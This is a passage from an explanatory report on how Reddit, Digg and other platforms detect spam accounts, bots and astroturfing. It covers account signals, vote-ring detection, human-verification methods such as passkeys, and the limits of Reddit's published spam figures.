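| Device | Browser, language settings and technical fingerprints of the connection | To check that the software is what it claims to be, and to find accounts that share a setup |

The record labels the text score "perspective spam", so the score probably came from Perspective, the classifier that Jigsaw is shutting down. The score was one item among many, and the network and email address look ordinary.

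The record doesn't include the weight of each signal, but invented numbers can show how such a system might combine them. Suppose 10% of comments from accounts less than a day old are spam, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that this text score is three times as common among spam comments as among acceptable ones, four reports are ten times as common, and a home connection is half as common. Multiplying the odds by 3, 10 and 0.5 gives 15 to 9, or a 63% chance that the comment is spam. If the same comment and reports came from an established member, the chance would be about 1.5%, assuming that only one in 1,000 comments from such members is spam.

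This is much more flexible than a karma threshold, because a newcomer whose other signals look good can still post. But most of the mistakes still affect newcomers. The multiplication also assumes that the signals are independent, as it did for Stack Overflow's signs of generated text. Four reports from friends of somebody the newcomer had argued with are much weaker evidence than four reports from strangers.

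### Links between accounts

Software can also judge an account by how others respond to it. According to Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020), people reject friend requests from fake accounts more often than those from real ones. The rejection rate alone is a poor test, because real people also get rejected and some users accept fake accounts. Facebook therefore looked at how well each recipient told fake accounts from real ones.

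Suppose Ana accepts 60% of requests from real people and 10% of requests from fake accounts, while Ben accepts 90% and 80%. Ana's acceptance multiplies the odds that the sender is real by six, while Ben's barely changes them.

Reddit can look for accounts that vote on the same posts. If two members each vote on a random 1% of a community's posts, about one in 100 of each member's votes should be on a post the other also voted on. Two accounts that share 60 votes in 100 may belong to one person or one vote seller, but they may also belong to friends with the same hobby.

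Volunteer moderators see much less of this information than the company does, and they have seen even less since 2025, when Reddit began letting users hide their posting history. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that bot farms used this feature to avoid moderators, although Reddit's own systems still have access to the hidden posts. One moderator suggested that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide their history, to "increase the $ cost of bot farming".

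### Where Reddit uses language models

Social Media Today quotes Reddit's July 2026 description of its current approach. Reddit checks "signals right when an account is created" to stop suspicious users before they post. For users who do get to post, it uses LLMs to catch "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior" that older systems missed. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) merges the two steps and describes LLMs as looking for suspicious activity from the moment of sign-up.

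The two-step version makes more sense, because a new account has written almost nothing for an LLM to read. Once accounts start posting, an LLM could detect that ten supposed customers praise the same chain lube for the same three reasons in different words, which a filter for copied text would miss. Comparing many comments also partly avoids the weakness of judging a single short text.

Reddit has also clarified its sitewide rule against interfering with the site. People may not use scripts or AI agents to create accounts in bulk, but they may run a single automated account if they register it and it carries a label. This rule is much easier to enforce from account data than a ban on generated comments, because the violation is in how people create the accounts.

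### What Reddit's spam figures leave out

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in June 2026 that the company's systems blocked "up to" 23 million spam views a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). In July the company said that each day it caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments and revoked nearly two million inauthentic votes. It also removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day.

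Reddit said users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in January to March 2026, but reports differ on which earlier period this was measured against. Engadget gives the previous three months. Social Media Today and The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, give the same period a year earlier. A fall since the previous quarter would be less impressive, because it might partly reflect the end of the Christmas shopping season.

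Reddit can also count only the spam that it eventually recognises. Suppose users saw 100 spam posts and Reddit later identified 50. If spammers then got better at avoiding detection, users might see 110, of which Reddit identified 40. Measured exposure would fall by 20% while real exposure rose by 10%. Reddit may have ways to correct for this, such as having people label random samples, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether real exposure fell.

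Reddit's users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, or about 12 million a day, so the 25,000 that the systems caught each day were about one in 480. If all 23 million blocked views came from those 25,000 items, they would have averaged 920 views each. That seems high for spam, so the two figures probably cover different sets of content.

The most important missing figure is the number of false positives. If 1% of the 100,000 accounts that Reddit removes daily belonged to honest people, 1,000 people a day would lose their accounts, or 365,000 a year. The same July post claims that false positives fell by over 40%, but that figure covers hate and violence, not these account removals.

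Appeals would reveal few of these mistakes, because some of the penalties are designed to go unnoticed. A shadow-banned member can keep posting for weeks without knowing that nobody sees their posts. Someone whose vote Reddit revokes has even less reason to suspect anything. Wrongly revoking one vote does little harm, but a person whose votes never count loses some say in what the community reads.

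### Digg's two months

Digg, a link-sharing site that once rivalled Reddit, opened a new version to the public on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Its founder, Kevin Rose, had bought back the brand in 2025. The new site shut down on 13 March, and its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed bots in a closing statement quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026).

Mezzell wrote that spammers had noticed almost immediately that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. The Verge (2026) quotes him as saying "We banned tens of thousands of accounts", and adds that Digg used both its own tools and outside ones. According to Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'*, he admitted that the company could no longer trust the site's votes and comments. Digg could not work without reliable votes because it used them to decide what people saw. When the relaunch was announced, Rose had told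 The Verge that AI could "remove the janitorial work of moderators and community ...".

Digg probably could not make much use of account signals. People who joined after the site opened to the public had less than two months to build a record of good posts before it closed, so account age and reputation could hardly distinguish them from spammers. Digg could still check networks and devices, but it lacked Reddit's 21 years of ordinary behaviour to compare suspicious accounts with. A new forum that attracts spammers on its first day has the same problem.

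The statement is still a company's explanation of its own failure. The Daily Dot quotes Digg's account on X as saying the company hadn't found "the right product-market fit", meaning not enough people wanted what it offered. Mezzell gave both bots and poor fit as reasons, and they are hard to separate because bots can drive away the people a new site needs. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many real members Digg had, or whether they would have stayed on a site without bots.

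### Proving that there is a person

On 25 March, less than two weeks after Digg closed, Reddit (2026) announced that it might ask suspicious accounts to confirm that a person was behind them. Huffman expected these checks to be rare and ruled out sitewide verification. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Permitted bots get an "[App]" label, so that users can assume everyone else is human. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) lists posting speed among the triggers for a check.

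Reddit described three methods, which prove different things.

| Method | What passing shows | Main drawback | Reddit's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, a login stored on a device that the owner unlocks, for example with a face or fingerprint | A person was probably present | One person can pass for many accounts | The starting point |
| Biometric service, such as World ID | One particular person is behind the account, without giving a name | Users must accept a biometric check | Favoured in principle |
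| Government ID, checked by another company | A person with an official document | "Least secure, least private", in Huffman's words | Only where the law requires it |

At first, Reddit used only on-device methods such as Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

A passkey check makes false positives much less harmful, as warnings do for people who post comments. Reddit had about 121 million daily users at the end of 2025. If its software wrongly suspected one in 10,000 of them on a given day, about 12,000 people would have to spend perhaps ten seconds unlocking a phone, which is far better than losing their accounts. Reddit can therefore use the check on accounts even when it isn't sure enough to ban them.

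The check also does little against a person who runs many accounts by hand or with some help from software. At ten seconds per check, one person could verify 360 accounts in an hour. A service that recognises individuals could prevent this by limiting how many accounts each person has, but it requires much more trust.

Many users objected to any verification, and some said they would leave if Reddit made identity checks compulsory. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who also backed the new Digg, agreed that something had to be done about fake content but wrote that he didn't know how to persuade Redditors to accept face-scanning, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). Reddit answered that it doesn't want to know who people are, and promised that no system it used would reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or their username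 and activity to the company doing the check. Where governments require ID, as in the United Kingdom and Australia, Reddit said it would design the process so that it never sees the document.

Those promises address privacy, but not the fear of being wrongly flagged. PPC Land describes a user who had lost an Instagram account after Instagram's software wrongly flagged her as a bot. She sent videos of herself, which didn't help, and she couldn't find a person to appeal to. Huffman's announcement doesn't mention an appeal for people who can't or won't complete Reddit's check.

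Users also worried that opponents could silence someone by reporting them as a bot. Huffman said he would like to count replies such as "nice post, bot" as reports. According to Gilbert, members of r/AskHistorians who accuse others of using AI are usually wrong, so Reddit would need to give such replies very little weight. If a mistaken accusation leads only to a passkey check, most people will pass it, but someone who has to complete one after every unpopular opinion may stop posting.

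### Real people who post a model's words

Suppose someone who joined the bicycle forum nine years ago asks a chatbot about the derailleur hanger and pastes its answer into a reply. The account's age, its home connection and its two posts a week all correctly indicate a person. If the forum asks for a passkey, the member unlocks their phone and passes. Better account checks won't change that result, because nothing is wrong with the account.

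Reddit CEO Steve Huffman called people who write with AI a "gray area" and said that the company would not act on it across the site for now, though communities could set their own rules. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises the company for earning $847 million in one quarter from advertising beside posts that it calls human conversation. Reddit's checks show only that a person probably controls the account.

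Paid promotion is also hard to find by checking accounts. Moderators told 404 Media that some promotional accounts have realistic posting histories and place brand names in busy threads at well-chosen moments, according to Mashable. Vijeh's *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* tested whether such accounts stand out, using 51,129 comments from six communities about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, 11.3% of brand mentions came from the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, the share was 31%, against 8% expected by chance.

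The accounts look less suspicious once one reads their histories. They were typically four and a half years old and had posted in 66 communities, the same as a comparison group. The posters may be paid, or they may love one brand of knife. A moderator who removed them for enthusiasm would lose many of the members who know most about knives.

Marketers also adapt to removals. Shanzila Ahmed, whose firm helps brands get chatbots to cite them, told Bloomberg that Reddit had taken down some of the firm's posts, and that the answer was to keep publishing new ones. Some of Ahmed's clients have created communities that they moderate themselves. Novaknown found votes on sale at two cents each and estimated that 40 cents' worth could lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. At that price, replacing the two million votes that Reddit revokes each day would cost about $40,000, split among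 everyone who buys them.

An AI agent that works through a person's own browser is even harder to tell from a human, because it may use the owner's account, device and home network. Its timing is then the main clue. If Reddit asks for proof of a human, the owner can pass the check by looking at the phone, then let the agent continue. A passkey shows that somebody was present for the check, but not that they wrote the comments before or after it.

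A site could record whether the text in a comment box was entered gradually or all at once, which is the closest that behaviour comes to revealing authorship. Stack Overflow's saved drafts gave it roughly this information, but the company concluded that drafts couldn't identify individual generated answers, since many honest people write elsewhere and paste. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer by hand would also go undetected.
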